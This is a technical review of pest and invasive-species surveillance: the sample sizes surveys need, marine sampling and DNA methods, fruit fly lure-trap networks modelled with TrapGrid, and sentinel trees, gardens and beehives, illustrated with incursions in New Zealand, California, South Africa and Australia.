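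That budget comes to nearly NZ$160 per transect inspection. Gould lists two finds from 7,000 inspections, which implies a cost of about NZ$550,000 per find. In 2008/09, inspectors surveyed more than 380 transects at 130 tourist sites and found no new pests, according to the New Zealand Farm Forestry Association. At two finds per 7,000 inspections, a survey of that size would average only about 0.1 finds, so the result is very weak evidence that tourists bring in few pests.

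By 2024/25 the annual number of finds had risen to 32 organisms new to New Zealand, according to KVH. They came from 974 submissions by field staff, which led to 1,133 identifications. Arrivals are unlikely to have risen sixteenfold in a decade. Better identification may explain much of the increase, since the identifications included bacteria, fungi, nematodes and viruses, and the national plant laboratory now routinely uses DNA sequencing to look for unknown pathogens. The laboratory also screened 306 samples for *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that kills many kinds of crops and trees, and all were negative. By the rule of three, that sets an upper limit of about 1% on the share of similar samples that would test positive.

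KVH's summary does not include outcomes for the 32 organisms. Gould's figures for earlier years suggest that most first records do not lead to an eradication campaign. In the three years to June 2014, the ministry investigated 2,265 notifications. It dealt with 435 (19%) by destroying or treating the organism or the goods carrying it, and started a formal response to 103 (5%). These notifications came from many sources, so the proportions for the land programme's finds could be quite different.

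Some of the 32 may also be organisms that had been established for a long time before anyone identified them, like many of the hotline's confirmed finds. If so, there would be little reason to act on them. The count of 32 is evidence that the programme can detect unfamiliar organisms, but it doesn't measure how many invasions the programme prevented.

### How many samples a harbour needs

Finding most of the non-native species in a harbour takes far fewer samples than finding the rarest, and a species that has just arrived will probably be among the rarest. Suppose a harbour contains ten non-native species: five live at 10% of the possible sampling sites, three at 2%, and two at only one site in 250. If a sample always detects the species at its site, 50 randomly placed samples will find about seven of the ten on average. It takes 250 samples to find about nine, and 750 to find nearly all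 of them.

Nobody knows how many species are present in a surveyed area, so the number found doesn't by itself show how many were missed. Auckland Council's *Kaipara Harbour marine pest survey May 2019* (2020), for example, used the national programme's methods at 280 sites and found 14 non-native species. Rarefaction is one way to judge whether more remain to be found. Analysts repeatedly draw smaller random sets from the samples and plot the average number of species against the number of samples. If the curve is still rising steeply at the full sample size, more species probably remain.

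*Towards a framework for invasive aquatic plant survey design in Great Lakes coastal areas* applied this method to nine surveys at five sites. The surveys had found 61 species of aquatic plants, about a fifth of them non-native. The analysis showed that surveyors would have needed more effort to have a 95% chance of detecting the rarest species at each site. Surveys performed better when proportionally more samples were taken in habitats likely to support plants. This approach depends on knowing what habitat a species needs, which surveyors may not know for an unexpected arrival.

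Estimates like these usually rely on established invaders or rare native species as stand-ins for new arrivals. In *Early detection monitoring for non-indigenous fishes*, Peterson, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) instead used two actual new arrivals, the white bass and the gizzard shad. Both fish had recently reached the port of Duluth-Superior on Lake Superior, where three kinds of survey were under way. The surveys differed in whether they targeted adult and juvenile fish or larvae, whether they collected fish or environmental DNA, and whether specialists identified the catch by appearance or by DNA.

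The number of samples needed for a 95% chance of detection varied with both the method and the species, so no single sample size is sufficient for a harbour. Surveys that used DNA for identification generally did as well as or better than the survey of adult and juvenile fish identified by appearance. However, the surveys also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of DNA. White bass had probably been in the port for up to five years before anyone detected them, while surveyors may have found gizzard shad in their first year there. Peterson and colleagues recommend combining methods.

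### Panels, scrapings and DNA

Scottish Natural Heritage's *Assessing the effectiveness of early warning systems for the detection of marine invasive non-native species* (2015) found settlement panels and scrapings reliable, especially in marinas. Both could be cost-effective if trained staff collected them during visits they were already making. Panels also indicate which species are reproducing at a site. Photographs of the panels did not work well because silt, cloudy water and poor image quality often made even large organisms impossible to identify. *Monitoring Non-Indigenous Species with Passive Sampling Methods in an Oceanic Island* (Ferrario, 2023) reports that in a trial on Madeira, PVC plates were best for attached organisms, while box-shaped samplers collected the most mobile animals.

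DNA analysis can detect far more organisms than a person can sort by eye, but the results depend heavily on what the surveyor collects. *Optimising molecular strategies and sample types for marine biosecurity surveys* (2026) used DNA to compare three types of sample. Water yielded 319 to 1,422 unique taxa (species or broader groups), settlement plates 126 to 208, and plankton tows 59 to 89. These counts include all kinds of organisms, most of them presumably native or harmless, so water's higher count does not prove that it is the best place to look for invaders. Only 0.7% to 4.6% of taxa were found across the different sample types, so a survey using only one type would have missed most of what the others detected.

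Physical samplers also work well with DNA analysis. In *A new sampling device for metabarcoding surveillance of port communities*, Zarcero, Antich and colleagues (2024) tested a device for collecting port organisms for metabarcoding, which sequences a marker gene from everything in a sample. The device captured the port's diversity as efficiently as settlement plates, and the team detected 38 non-native species in a single port. They also compiled a database of genetic sequences from non-native species in the Mediterranean, because metabarcoding can identify only species that have a reference sequence.

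In Sweden, DNA from panels and plankton yielded 34 non-native species, according to the Swedish Agency for Marine and Water Management's *Genomik-baserade metoder i miljöövervakningen* (2022). For 20 of them, specialists still had to determine whether the species was alien or invasive in Sweden. DNA thus reduces sorting but adds work in checking the results. *Nine Lessons about Aquatic Invasive Species from the North Temperate Lakes* reports mixed success with environmental DNA for two sparse non-native species, and predicts that very sparse populations in large areas will remain hard to detect.

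### Slow identifications and unlisted sites

Even after collecting a specimen, surveyors can find it hard to tell whether the species is native. The Ministry for the Environment notes that up to 30% of species in relatively well-studied coastal communities are cryptogenic, meaning that nobody knows whether they are native. A sponge that surveyors collected in Whangārei Harbour in 2015–16 had not been recorded in New Zealand before, but specialists concluded that it was an undescribed native species. Few people can make such judgements for any given group of animals. New Zealand's last national review of non-native sea squirts, a common group on hulls and pontoons, dates from 2010.

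Specialists also spend much of their time on samples that contain nothing new. In Gould's figures for plant pests from 2011 to 2014, 42% of reports from biosecurity contractors were positive, compared with 8% of reports from the general public. The national plant laboratory carried out 96,261 tests in 2023/24, about two-thirds of them for surveillance and investigations.

New Zealand's worst marine invasion began outside the ports and marinas listed in its marine survey programme. *The Anatomy of an Invasion* (Scott, 2024) describes how a botanist fishing off Great Barrier Island in June 2021 noticed an odd seaweed and posted it on iNaturalist. A researcher from a Mexican university saw the post, recognised a kind of *Caulerpa* not known from New Zealand and alerted a scientist there, who told the authorities on 5 July. When divers surveyed the bay in August, the seaweed already covered about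 44 of its 88 hectares. The programme had been looking for a close relative, *Caulerpa taxifolia*, but only at the listed sites.

In November, DNA analysis showed two new species of *Caulerpa* around the island, which only genetic tests can tell apart. In one harbour, the seaweed's recorded area increased from 10 square metres in September to 1,750 in December. At that rate of spread, a patch too small for divers to notice in one survey could be very large by the next, six months later.

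Scott thinks an anchor, its chain or other boating gear probably brought the seaweed to New Zealand. It may have arrived first in the Bay of Islands, the main entry point for visiting boats, where people found it only later. The marine programme surveys Opua, the bay's port of entry, but the shipping analysis that led to Napier's addition to the programme left out private recreational boats.

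## Lure traps and trap networks

A lure trap attracts a pest and holds it until someone checks the trap, whereas inspectors at ports and depots have to search the places where a pest might be hiding. The largest trap networks are set for fruit flies, whose larvae feed inside fruit and vegetables. Countries free of these flies watch for them closely, because even one find can disrupt fruit exports.

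### Lures and traps

Traps for moths usually contain a synthetic copy of the pheromone, or scent, that females release to attract mates, so they catch only males. Many fruit fly traps also catch only males, but they use compounds called parapheromones, which strongly attract mature males. *Review of surveillance systems for tephritid fruit fly threats* (Kean, Manoukis and Dominiak, 2023) describes the three in general use. Trimedlure attracts the Mediterranean fruit fly, or medfly, and its close relatives. Cuelure attracts the Queensland fruit fly, the melon fly and at least 55 other crop pests. Methyl eugenol attracts the Oriental fruit fly and at least 22 others.

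Food baits such as yeast or protein attract both sexes and many more species, including blowflies that inspectors have to sort out. Liquid baits may need refilling twice a week, and their range is often short. In one Hawaiian trial, a yeast-baited trap caught only 3.6% of the melon flies released 10 metres away.

New Zealand's standard trap is a one-litre plastic pot with four entry holes, a lure and a strip of insecticide. Inspectors hang it about 1.5 metres up in a fruit tree and move it to whichever tree on the property has the most ripening fruit. They replace trimedlure every 8 weeks and the other two lures every 12. California's main trap has a sticky base instead. Most programmes check their traps every two weeks.

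New Zealand inspectors send every fly-like insect of about the right size to a laboratory. Californian inspectors leave suspect flies on the sticky insert and send in the whole insert. Agencies also plant dead "audit flies" in traps to test whether inspectors and laboratories notice them.

### How distance affects capture

TrapGrid, a computer model developed at the US Department of Agriculture, is a standard way to estimate a network's sensitivity. It gives an insect at distance d from a trap this probability of capture:

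2 / (e^(λd) + e^(-λd))

The probability of capture is 1 at the trap and falls towards zero with distance. The parameter λ sets how fast it falls, and at a distance of 1/λ the insect has about a 65% chance of being caught. With several traps, the model multiplies the insect's chances of escaping each one, as in the formula for repeated samples.

Suppose 1/λ is 20 metres and an insect is 100 metres from a trap. Then λd is 5, and the probability of capture is 2 / (148.4 + 0.007), or 0.013. If four traps are each 100 metres away, the insect escapes them all with probability 0.987^4, or 0.95, so its chance of capture is about 0.05.

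Stutts, Caton and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impacts of trap and lure costs and attractiveness*, collected estimates of 1/λ for the three main fruit fly lures. The last two columns below are calculated from these estimates using the formula.

| Lure | Target species | 1/λ (metres) | Chance of capture at 50 metres | Chance of capture at 100 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimedlure | Medfly | 10 | 1.3% | 0.01% |
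| Cuelure | Melon fly | 27 | 31% | 5% |
| Methyl eugenol | Oriental fruit fly | 36 | 47% | 12% |

Adding up the formula over all distances gives each trap an effective sampling area of about 11.5/λ², or roughly 0.1 hectares for trimedlure, 0.8 for cuelure and 1.5 for methyl eugenol. Because the area is proportional to the square of 1/λ, a methyl eugenol trap covers about 13 times as much ground as a trimedlure trap, although its 1/λ is less than four times as long.

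Even good lures leave most of the ground between traps uncovered. In a grid with traps 400 metres apart, a fly in the middle of four traps is 283 metres from each, and trimedlure has practically no effect at that distance. The network therefore relies on flies moving. TrapGrid simulates this movement as random, but researchers know its rate only roughly. Early work with the model assumed a rate for the medfly about 80 times the one that Stutts and colleagues used. Over two weeks, the higher rate implies a typical displacement of about 2.4 kilometres, and the lower rate about 260 metres.

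Stutts and colleagues simulated a 30-day survey with 6.25 traps per square kilometre baited with trimedlure, the same density baited with cuelure, and 0.8 per square kilometre baited with methyl eugenol. The average chance of capturing an individual male was 19% for the medfly, 51% for the melon fly and 30% for the Oriental fruit fly. If catches are independent, the chance that ten male medflies would all escape capture for the 30 days is about 12%.

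### Trap density and cost

Kean and colleagues list the usual distance between traps in several programmes. The densities below follow from those distances.

| Programme | Distance between traps | Traps per square kilometre, for each lure |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, trimedlure and cuelure | 400 metres | 6.25 |
| New Zealand, methyl eugenol | 1,200 metres | 0.7 |
| Australia, most urban areas | 400 metres | 6.25 |
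| Australia, fruit-growing areas | 1,000 metres | 1 |
| California, urban areas | 725 metres | 1.9 |
| New South Wales, exotic species | 5,000 metres | 0.04 |

Of these programmes, only New Zealand's uses different densities for strong and weak lures. California's network is sparser but covers a much larger area, with about 95,000 traps. New South Wales recently thinned out its traps after 20 years without detecting an exotic fruit fly. Officials there think one is unlikely to become established, partly because the resident Queensland fruit fly seems to keep the medfly out.

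Labour accounts for most of the cost. The simulated survey for all three groups of flies covered 201 square kilometres with 2,696 traps and cost about 86,000 dollars for 30 days at US prices, or 32 dollars per trap. Traps and lures made up 14% of that, and wages for visiting the traps made up the rest. The total excludes travel to the area and laboratory identification. In a separate test of the cost model, raising or lowering the price of traps by half changed the total by 5%, while doing the same to the number of traps changed it by 50%.

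The same team also costed a survey for the navel orangeworm, a moth whose larvae damage almonds and other nuts. It used 760 pheromone traps at 4.6 per square kilometre and cost 17,605 dollars for 30 days, or 23 dollars per trap. The team estimated the chance of capture at 44%, but assumed a value of 19 metres for 1/λ because nobody had measured it for this lure.

Trapping grids are often based more on custom than on evidence. Fang, Caton and colleagues (2022) report in *Simulation-based evaluation of two insect trapping grids for delimitation surveys* that American agencies used square grids for decades without rigorously testing them. Researchers have since measured how spongy moth catches fall with distance from the trap, and *Bounds on Absolute Gypsy Moth Population Density* suggests these measurements could lead to a more economical grid.

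### Single flies in Auckland

New Zealand has almost 8,000 fruit fly traps, more than half of them in Auckland. About 3,500 contain cuelure, 3,500 trimedlure and 800 methyl eugenol. The traps are in place from September to June, mostly near ports, airports and densely populated areas. Kiwifruit Vine Health (KVH) reports that Biosecurity New Zealand, the government agency in charge, plans to add more than 1,100 traps in the 2026–27 season, mainly in areas of urban growth.

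Kean and colleagues cite an estimate that the network has a 59% chance of catching at least one of the first 100 male medflies in the country. The chance is 83% for the Queensland fruit fly and 66% for the Oriental fruit fly. These estimates allow for flies that arrive where there are no traps. By the time any of the three species has produced 10,000 males, the chance that a trap or a member of the public has detected it is above 99%.

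On 7 January 2026, the agency identified a male Queensland fruit fly from a trap in the Auckland suburb of Mt Roskill. RNZ's *Fruit fly found in Auckland suburb; restrictions in place* (2026) reports that officials restricted the movement of fruit and vegetables out of the area and planned to check traps daily within 200 metres of the find and every three days out to 1,500 metres. Staff also cut open local fruit to look for larvae. They found no sign of breeding, and the operation ended after six weeks.

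Days later, on 25 February, a trap in Papatoetoe, another Auckland suburb, caught a male Oriental fruit fly. Staff had set 114 extra traps by 28 February, according to RNZ's *No further fruit flies spotted in Papatoetoe in Auckland* (2026). On 2 March they found three more males, and genetic tests showed that these were related to the first. The strictest controls then covered about 1,400 properties. Biosecurity New Zealand closed the response after five weeks of trapping. It had used 172 traps and found no more flies, and it concluded that there was no breeding population.

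The four related males could have been siblings from one piece of imported fruit, or the offspring of flies that had bred in the suburb. The traps caught no more of the flies afterwards, which favours the first explanation. In the simulation, ten remaining males all escaped traps at ordinary density for a month only about 3% of the time, and the traps in Papatoetoe were much closer together. But methyl eugenol doesn't attract females, so the search for larvae in fallen fruit was an important second check.

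Some incursions lead to breeding. Auckland had established populations of medflies in 1996 and Queensland fruit flies in 2015, and New Zealand eradicated both.

### How trap networks fail

Some pests have no good lure. The cucumber fruit fly, the olive fruit fly and the *Anastrepha* flies of the Americas respond poorly to all three male lures, so agencies rely on food baits. Lures for wood-boring beetles are often even weaker. Stutts and colleagues estimated that one lure for the tiger longicorn beetle, a pest of mulberry trees, had a 1/λ of only 1.2 metres. A survey of 18 square kilometres with 3,521 of these traps would cost about 70,000 dollars and have a 9% chance of catching any given beetle.

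Another lure caught about five times as many of these beetles in field trials. Stutts and colleagues calculated that 112 traps with this lure would do almost as well for about $4,500, but this probably overstates the saving. They made the distance 1/λ five times as long. Because a trap's sampling area grows with the square of 1/λ, a fivefold catch implies a distance only about 2.2 times as long. If each trap with the better lure replaces five of the others, the survey would need about 700 traps, which is still a large reduction.

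A single mated female can start a population, but a network that uses only male lures will not detect her. It can detect only her sons, if any survive to maturity. Feeding on certain fruits, such as tropical almond, can also make males less responsive to the lures. Food-baited traps catch some of the flies that male lures miss. In California, which has similar numbers of both kinds of trap for the medfly, protein-baited traps have made first detections about as often as traps baited with trimedlure, a male lure.

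Traps also lose sensitivity if nobody maintains them. Lures evaporate faster in heat, so California replaces trimedlure every 4 weeks in summer and as rarely as every 12 weeks in winter. If an old lure's range (1/λ) falls by half, the trap covers only a quarter of its former area. Sticky traps stop holding insects once flies or dust cover them. Putting several lures in one trap saves visits but can also reduce sensitivity. In trials in Western Australia, traps with all three lures caught about 75% fewer medflies than traps with trimedlure alone.

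An empty trap can mean that there are no flies or that the trap isn't working, and it can be hard to tell which, as in Hawaii. From 2009 to 2013, traps on the island of Oahu caught 8.5 million fruit flies of four established species. Between 2006 and 2023, the same programme caught only one fly of a new species. Hawaii receives millions of visitors a year, and Kean and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that few new flies arrive. Traps with male lures can quickly fill with established flies, making it easier for a newcomer to escape.

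New South Wales has one methyl eugenol trap per 25 square kilometres, so its traps cover about 0.06% of the ground at any moment, compared with about 1% in New Zealand's grid. Another 20 years without a catch there would be much weaker evidence of absence than the same record from a dense network.

### Repeated catches in California

Traps in California catch exotic fruit flies every year, often in places where they have caught the same species before. State and federal agencies usually respond with an eradication programme and later declare the flies eradicated. There is disagreement over whether the later catches are new arrivals or come from populations that were never eradicated.

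Papadopoulos, Plant and Carey (2013), in *From trickle to flood*, argue that at least five fruit fly species, and perhaps nine or more, are established in California in numbers too small for traps to detect reliably. They divided the state's main problem areas into squares 14 kilometres wide. After an Oriental fruit fly was caught in a square in the Los Angeles area, the chance of another catch there was 45% within one year and 94% within ten. For the medfly, the chances were 32% and 64%.

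They also point out that other warm states intercept many fruit flies at their borders but rarely catch any in the field. If new arrivals explained California's catches, those states should have similar problems. Searchers in California have found larvae too, including medfly larvae at 572 locations. Larvae are good evidence that flies bred locally, but not that the population lasted for years.

Repeated catches in the same places could also arise if new flies keep arriving there. To test this, Papadopoulos and colleagues compared the real pattern with random arrivals among squares that had already had an infestation, and found that catches recurred in the same squares more often than expected by chance. But the test treated all these squares as equally suitable and well trapped, which the team acknowledges makes the result look stronger than it is. A neighbourhood with many travellers, fruit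 trees and traps would have repeated catches even if each population there died out.

Kean and colleagues report that most researchers and officials favour repeated arrivals. McInnis, Hendrichs and colleagues (2017), in *Can Polyphagous Invasive Tephritid Pest Populations Escape Detection for Years*, stress that California samples more than 300,000 properties a year by moving its traps every four to six weeks. They also cite a failure rate of about 7% among 211 fruit fly eradication and emergency programmes worldwide. This figure is less persuasive if "success" meant only that the traps stayed empty for the required time, because the dispute is about whether empty traps are good evidence of eradication.

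*Ultra-low, cryptic tropical fruit fly populations* (2014) summarises a separate critique, which argues that repeated catches can neither explain nor confirm establishment. The critique favours models of how temperature and other conditions affect the flies' survival and breeding, which it says accurately predict where the medfly and olive fruit fly can live.

Zhao, Hui and colleagues (2019), in *The failure of success*, divided California into squares 10 kilometres wide and found that the Oriental fruit fly had appeared in 166 of them by 2017. It returned to 89 of these squares, 487 times in total. In 162 cases it came back the next year, and in 39 it came back after more than ten years without a catch.

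A resident population seems unlikely to explain the long gaps, based on the TrapGrid simulation. At the simulated 30% monthly chance of capture, a population with just one trappable male a month would have less than a 2% chance of going undetected for a year, and almost no chance of going undetected for ten. California's methyl eugenol traps are also more than twice as dense as the simulated ones. A population that small could easily die out by chance, too. The next-year recurrences are more ambiguous, since a few survivors could have escaped capture for several months.

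This calculation depends on the traps working as well as the model predicts. Papadopoulos and colleagues think that people grossly overestimate the chance of finding small populations, and flies in a poorly trapped area could survive longer. Zhao and colleagues agree with them, but also cite a 1952 report that methyl eugenol can attract flies from about a kilometre away. The TrapGrid formula gives practically no chance of capture at that distance, so the model may understate the traps' sensitivity for this species.

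Genetic tests could settle more of these cases. Flies caught in successive years should closely resemble one another genetically if they come from a resident population, while separate arrivals will often match different foreign sources. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite two studies of Californian medflies that were consistent with continuous populations, though they accept that flies may also have been introduced repeatedly. *Genomic Tracing Reveals Multiple Independent Occurrences of Bactrocera dorsalis in Belgium* (Vanbergen, Deschepper and colleagues, 2025) used whole-genome sequencing and found that Oriental fruit flies had arrived in the country on several separate occasions.

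Either explanation justifies extra traps and treatment after a catch, but there is practical disagreement over how long to continue. California can declare success once about three fly generations pass without a catch, and a typical programme against the Oriental fruit fly lasts six months. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, extending programmes to 12 months significantly reduced both recurrence and spread. Overall, they estimated that halving the invasion would take about twice the spending.

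## Sentinel plants, gardens and beehives

A sentinel is a plant, beehive or other host that people inspect regularly because pests would show on it early. It attracts whatever can feed on it, including species nobody has thought to look for, whereas a lure trap works only on species that respond to its lure, so somebody has to choose the targets in advance.

Some sentinel plants help identify potential pests before they arrive. A country plants its own tree species abroad and records which local insects and fungi attack them. These plantings can't detect an incursion at home, but the results show which pests to look for.

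Other sentinels can reveal pests that have already arrived. In botanic gardens and arboreta (collections of living trees), inspectors can check many kinds of tree in one place for unfamiliar damage. Agencies also keep hosts, such as beehives, near ports so that new pests will reach them early.

### European trees in China

Most of the foreign plant pests that have recently established in Europe came from Asia, and many recent invaders had caused no known damage in their native range. In *Planting Sentinel European Trees in Eastern Asia as a Novel Method*, Roques, Fan and colleagues (2015) tested whether European trees planted in Asia could reveal such insects before they reached Europe. From 2007 to 2011, the team grew seven European species in China: sessile oak, cork oak, holm oak, beech, hornbeam, silver fir and evergreen cypress.

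The seedlings were 1 to 1.5 metres tall. Four of the species were planted in a nursery district near Beijing in 2007, and all seven were planted on a farm surrounded by forest near Fuyang, in eastern China, in 2008. Each site had 100 seedlings of each of its species, in four separate blocks of 25. From May to October, surveyors visited the Beijing site every month and the Fuyang site every two weeks. They examined each seedling and then beat it over a sheet to dislodge insects. They tried to rear some of the larvae to adulthood on the seedlings and kept others for DNA analysis.

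| | Beijing | Fuyang |
|---|---|---|
| Seedlings planted | 400 | 700 |
| Seedlings alive in November 2010 | 99 | 86 |
| Insects collected | 54 | 542 |
| Insect species | 8 | 96 |

No species appeared at both sites, so either site alone would have given a very incomplete picture. Roques and colleagues suggest that insect numbers near Beijing may have been kept low by pest control in the surrounding nurseries.

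The total of 104 species overstates the threat because it includes insects that probably fed on the trees only in passing. Surveyors found 38 of the species on more than five seedlings in at least two different years, and Roques and colleagues consider these capable of switching to European trees if they reached Europe. Only six species are known to have developed from larva to adult on the seedlings, but the true number may be higher because the team could not test every species.

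European quarantine services had intercepted almost none of these insects. One of the most abundant was a bagworm moth, whose caterpillars live in cases that hang from leaves. In later quarantine tests in France, the moth developed easily on most European broadleaved trees and produced several generations a year. It may spend the winter as eggs on twigs, which inspectors could easily miss on imported plants.

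The number of insect species found at Fuyang rose steadily for three years and then began to level off. Roques and colleagues conclude that three years is long enough for such an experiment. But nearly 90% of the seedlings there had died before the final season, which could also explain why surveyors found fewer new species.

A related method, the sentinel nursery, tests what an exporting country's own plants might carry. For *Sentinel nurseries to assess the phytosanitary risks from insect pests*, Kenis, Li and colleagues (2018) grew five Asian plants at two sites in China and monitored them for two years. All five are sold to Europe. A review by Raffa, Brockerhoff and colleagues, *Approaches to Forecasting Damage by Invasive Forest Insects and Pathogens*, reports that the study found 220 pairings of an insect with a host plant. Only 32% of these were already known, so an importing country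 that relied on published records would have missed most of them.

### From a damaged leaf to a named pest

Fungi are harder to trace than insects. In *Sentinel Trees as a Tool to Forecast Invasions of Alien Plant Pathogens*, Vettraino, Roques and colleagues (2015) studied the fungi on European oaks at Fuyang. Nobody had recorded which fungi the plants carried before they left Europe, so the team couldn't confirm that the fungi they found were Asian.

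Morales-Rodríguez, Anslan and colleagues (2019), in *Forewarned is forearmed*, proposed a common procedure that would avoid this problem and make results from different countries comparable. Its main steps are:

1. Before exporting seeds or other planting material, sequence DNA from a sample to find out which microbes it already carries.
2. Inspect whole plants for every type of damage, if possible at least three times a year, in spring, summer and autumn.
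3. Photograph the plant, the damaged part and any visible organism before cutting anything. Classify the damage, for example as leaf mines, galls or sunken bark, to narrow down the possible causes.
4. Take samples with clean tools. For a disease, include the edge where healthy tissue meets infected tissue, to avoid collecting only fungi that moved in later. Collect insects while they are feeding, to exclude those that landed there by chance. Take some healthy tissue for comparison.
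5. Label every sample with the place, coordinates, host plant, date, collector and a unique number. Keep insects in alcohol, at 70% for identification by appearance or 96% for DNA analysis, and keep wood and roots damp at 5 to 8°C.
6. Identify the organism by both appearance and DNA. Rear larvae to adults where possible, because most identification guides cover only adults. Try to grow fungi on several media and at several temperatures, since nobody knows what an unknown species needs.
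7. Test whether the organism causes the damage. For a microbe, infect a healthy plant and see whether the same disease develops. For an insect, check that it can complete its life cycle on the plant, or at least that it returns year after year.
8. Discuss the finding with the national plant health agency before adding it to a shared database.

Trees growing abroad have not evolved defences against the local pests and are likely to show symptoms, so inspectors start from visible damage. But plants in a sentinel nursery have evolved alongside the local pests and may carry them without symptoms, so inspectors there must also sample plants that look healthy.

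### A shot hole borer in South Africa

The polyphagous shot hole borer is an Asian beetle about two millimetres long. Females tunnel into living trees and carry in a fungus that the beetles and their larvae eat. The fungus blocks the tree's supply of water and nutrients, and can kill it. In 2017, researchers checking tree health in a botanical garden in Pietermaritzburg, South Africa, noticed signs of beetle attack on London plane trees. They were working for a project set up the year before to use gardens as sentinels.

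*The polyphagous shot hole borer (PSHB) and its fungal symbiont Fusarium euwallaceae* (Paap, de Beer and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team identified the cause. They chiselled away the bark around suspected entry holes, sampled the stained wood and took a section of infested branch to the laboratory. The branch contained two adult females but no eggs or larvae. DNA from one beetle matched a strain that had already invaded Israel and California. The team also grew the fungus from the stained wood and put it into healthy cut shoots, where it caused significantly longer lesions than those in the untreated controls. They recovered the fungus from all the infected shoots.

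Paap and colleagues call this the first verified case in which a sentinel project detected a damaging invasive forest pest. The detection was not early, however, because the species had been in the region for at least five years. A DNA barcoding project had sequenced an unidentified beetle collected in 2012 in Durban, about 50 kilometres away, and its DNA matched the same strain.

A garden with only a few trees of each species will usually detect a pest late. Suppose a garden has five plane trees, each as likely to be infested as others in the region. If one plane tree in 1,000 is infested, there is a 0.5% chance that the garden has at least one infested tree. If one in ten is infested, the chance is 41%. An inspector also has to notice the damage.

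A shot hole borer population can also grow from very few beetles. According to van Rooyen, Paap and colleagues (2021), in *The polyphagous shot hole borer beetle*, an unmated female can lay eggs that develop into males, then mate with these sons. A shortage of mates, one cause of the Allee effect, therefore doesn't prevent her from reproducing.

Researchers had already reported in 2013 that the beetle had attacked 207 of 335 tree species in two heavily infested botanical gardens in Los Angeles County, including several native to southern Africa. South Africa could have learned from this report that the beetle was a threat, but not when it had reached the country.

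The detection in Pietermaritzburg did not lead to a rapid response either. Paap (2020) wrote in *Trees in South Africa are under attack* that more than two years later there was still no strategic action plan. By 2021 the beetle had reached eight of the country's nine provinces. Van Rooyen and colleagues list 130 host plant species there, including 48 in which the beetle can breed.

Gardens can reveal diseases as well as insects. The International Plant Sentinel Network (IPSN) reported South Africa's first record of a microbe that rots asparagus, found at Kirstenbosch, a botanical garden in Cape Town. But gardens also import and exchange plants, which can bring in pests. *Towards a global sentinel plants research strategy to prevent new introductions* (Migliorini, Auger-Rozenberg and colleagues, 2023) traces invasions to botanical gardens, including that of chestnut blight, a fungal disease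 that devastated American chestnuts.

### Beehives at the Port of Newcastle

Australia keeps sentinel beehives at ports mainly to detect mites that attack honeybees. The most feared is the varroa mite, which feeds on bees and their young and spreads viruses between them. One way to check a hive is to treat it with a chemical that kills mites and then examine a sticky sheet at the bottom for fallen mites.

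In June 2022, inspectors found varroa mites in sentinel hives at the Port of Newcastle in New South Wales. Authorities restricted the movement of bees and destroyed colonies around infested sites. In September 2023, the national group overseeing the response decided that eradication was no longer technically feasible. New detections had shown that the mite was more widespread, and had been in Australia longer, than officials first thought. The exact date of its arrival is unknown.

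The port hives detected the mite, but too late for eradication to succeed. A sentinel hive can pick up varroa only if an infested bee enters it or its own bees bring mites back. Beekeepers can carry infested colonies hundreds of kilometres by lorry. Hives at the port cannot detect the new infestations that result, so finding them depends on inspecting other colonies.

### Young trees, stressed trees and too few trees

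A sentinel tree may be a poor substitute for a tree in its native forest. The seedlings for Fuyang spent several weeks in quarantine without water before planting, which probably weakened them. Roques and colleagues could not tell whether this stress had attracted insects that would ignore a healthy tree. The plots also contained no wood-boring insects, because these generally need larger trees. Their absence from five-year-old oaks is therefore not evidence that mature oaks are safe.

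Stress is less of a problem when the aim is to find new arrivals. If a pest attacks weakened trees first, it may be found sooner on a stressed street tree than on a healthy one. Raffa and colleagues count this as an advantage of using urban trees as sentinels. The same stress would be misleading in a planting abroad, where researchers want to know how pests there would affect healthy forests at home.

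Plantings abroad can also lead researchers to underestimate a threat, because the local predators, parasites and diseases that control a pest are still present. An insect that causes little damage to a European oak in China could cause far more in Europe if those enemies were missing. According to Raffa and colleagues, this matters more for insects that eat leaves or suck sap than for wood borers. Many pests also reach damaging numbers only where their host grows in large, single-species stands.

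The plots are very small by comparison. The 700 seedlings at Fuyang, spaced 50 centimetres apart, needed only about 175 square metres. Larger areas of foreign trees attract more insect species, but Raffa and colleagues say it is difficult to calculate how much planting is needed to detect every important threat. The sensitivity of a planting is therefore usually unknown, which makes it hard to interpret a result in which no pests are found.

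Longer studies would help because trees would have time to mature and pests that are rare in most years would have more chances to appear, but it can be hard to keep a site for that long. According to a news report in Science (2020), a Chinese farmer destroyed one of Roques's plantings after seeing the insect damage, not realising the damage was the purpose of the experiment. Other potential partners refused access because they feared the trees would bring European pests to Asia.

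Researchers also struggle to identify what they find. Roques and colleagues identified only 27 of their 104 insects to species, even with DNA. Raffa and colleagues class 79% of the fungal associations recorded at Fuyang as involving undescribed species. Agencies normally begin a formal risk analysis only once a pest has a scientific description, so undescribed species are the hardest to act on. DNA alone doesn't show that an organism is alive, and some fungi, including rusts, will not grow without a living host.

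Supporters of sentinel plantings argue that lists of known pests and models based on past invasions leave out species that have never caused noticeable harm. Most of the insects found in China were such species. International trade rules also require scientific evidence of risk before a country bans an import, and a sentinel tree can provide some of that evidence before the pest has invaded anywhere.

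Foreign trees have sometimes revealed a serious threat. Researchers found a previously unknown beetle destroying American sweetgums planted near Shanghai, and *Science* reports that China responded by banning imports of the tree. Eucalyptus plantations in Brazil showed that a fungal disease called myrtle rust could threaten related trees on other continents, and the disease later reached some of them. These examples show that the method can identify real dangers, but not how often it misses them or raises false alarms.

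### Combining arboreta with new plantings

Arboreta already have the mature trees that new plantings lack, but usually only a few of each species. Researchers surveying aphids at Christchurch Botanic Gardens in New Zealand examined 86 conifers of 62 species. Raffa and colleagues report that 37% of the 35 aphid–host pairings found were new. This suggests that even a small collection can yield new information, although one or two trees can't show how much damage an aphid would do across a forest.

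Migliorini and colleagues describe HOMED, a European project that combined the two approaches in France, Italy, Switzerland, China and South Africa from 2019 to 2022. Most of the new plantings had 50 trees of each species, in blocks of 25, and researchers inspected them every month during the growing season. They bought the trees from local nurseries or grew them from seed, which avoided the long quarantine that had harmed the seedlings in China. The trees generally survived well.

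Researchers also checked 14 French arboreta every week for particular invasive insects, and examined 20 foreign tree species in South African arboreta for insects and fungi. The existing trees cost the project almost nothing to maintain and greatly increased detections of bark beetles and wood borers, which rarely develop in saplings. However, pests high in the crown were often difficult or impossible to see.

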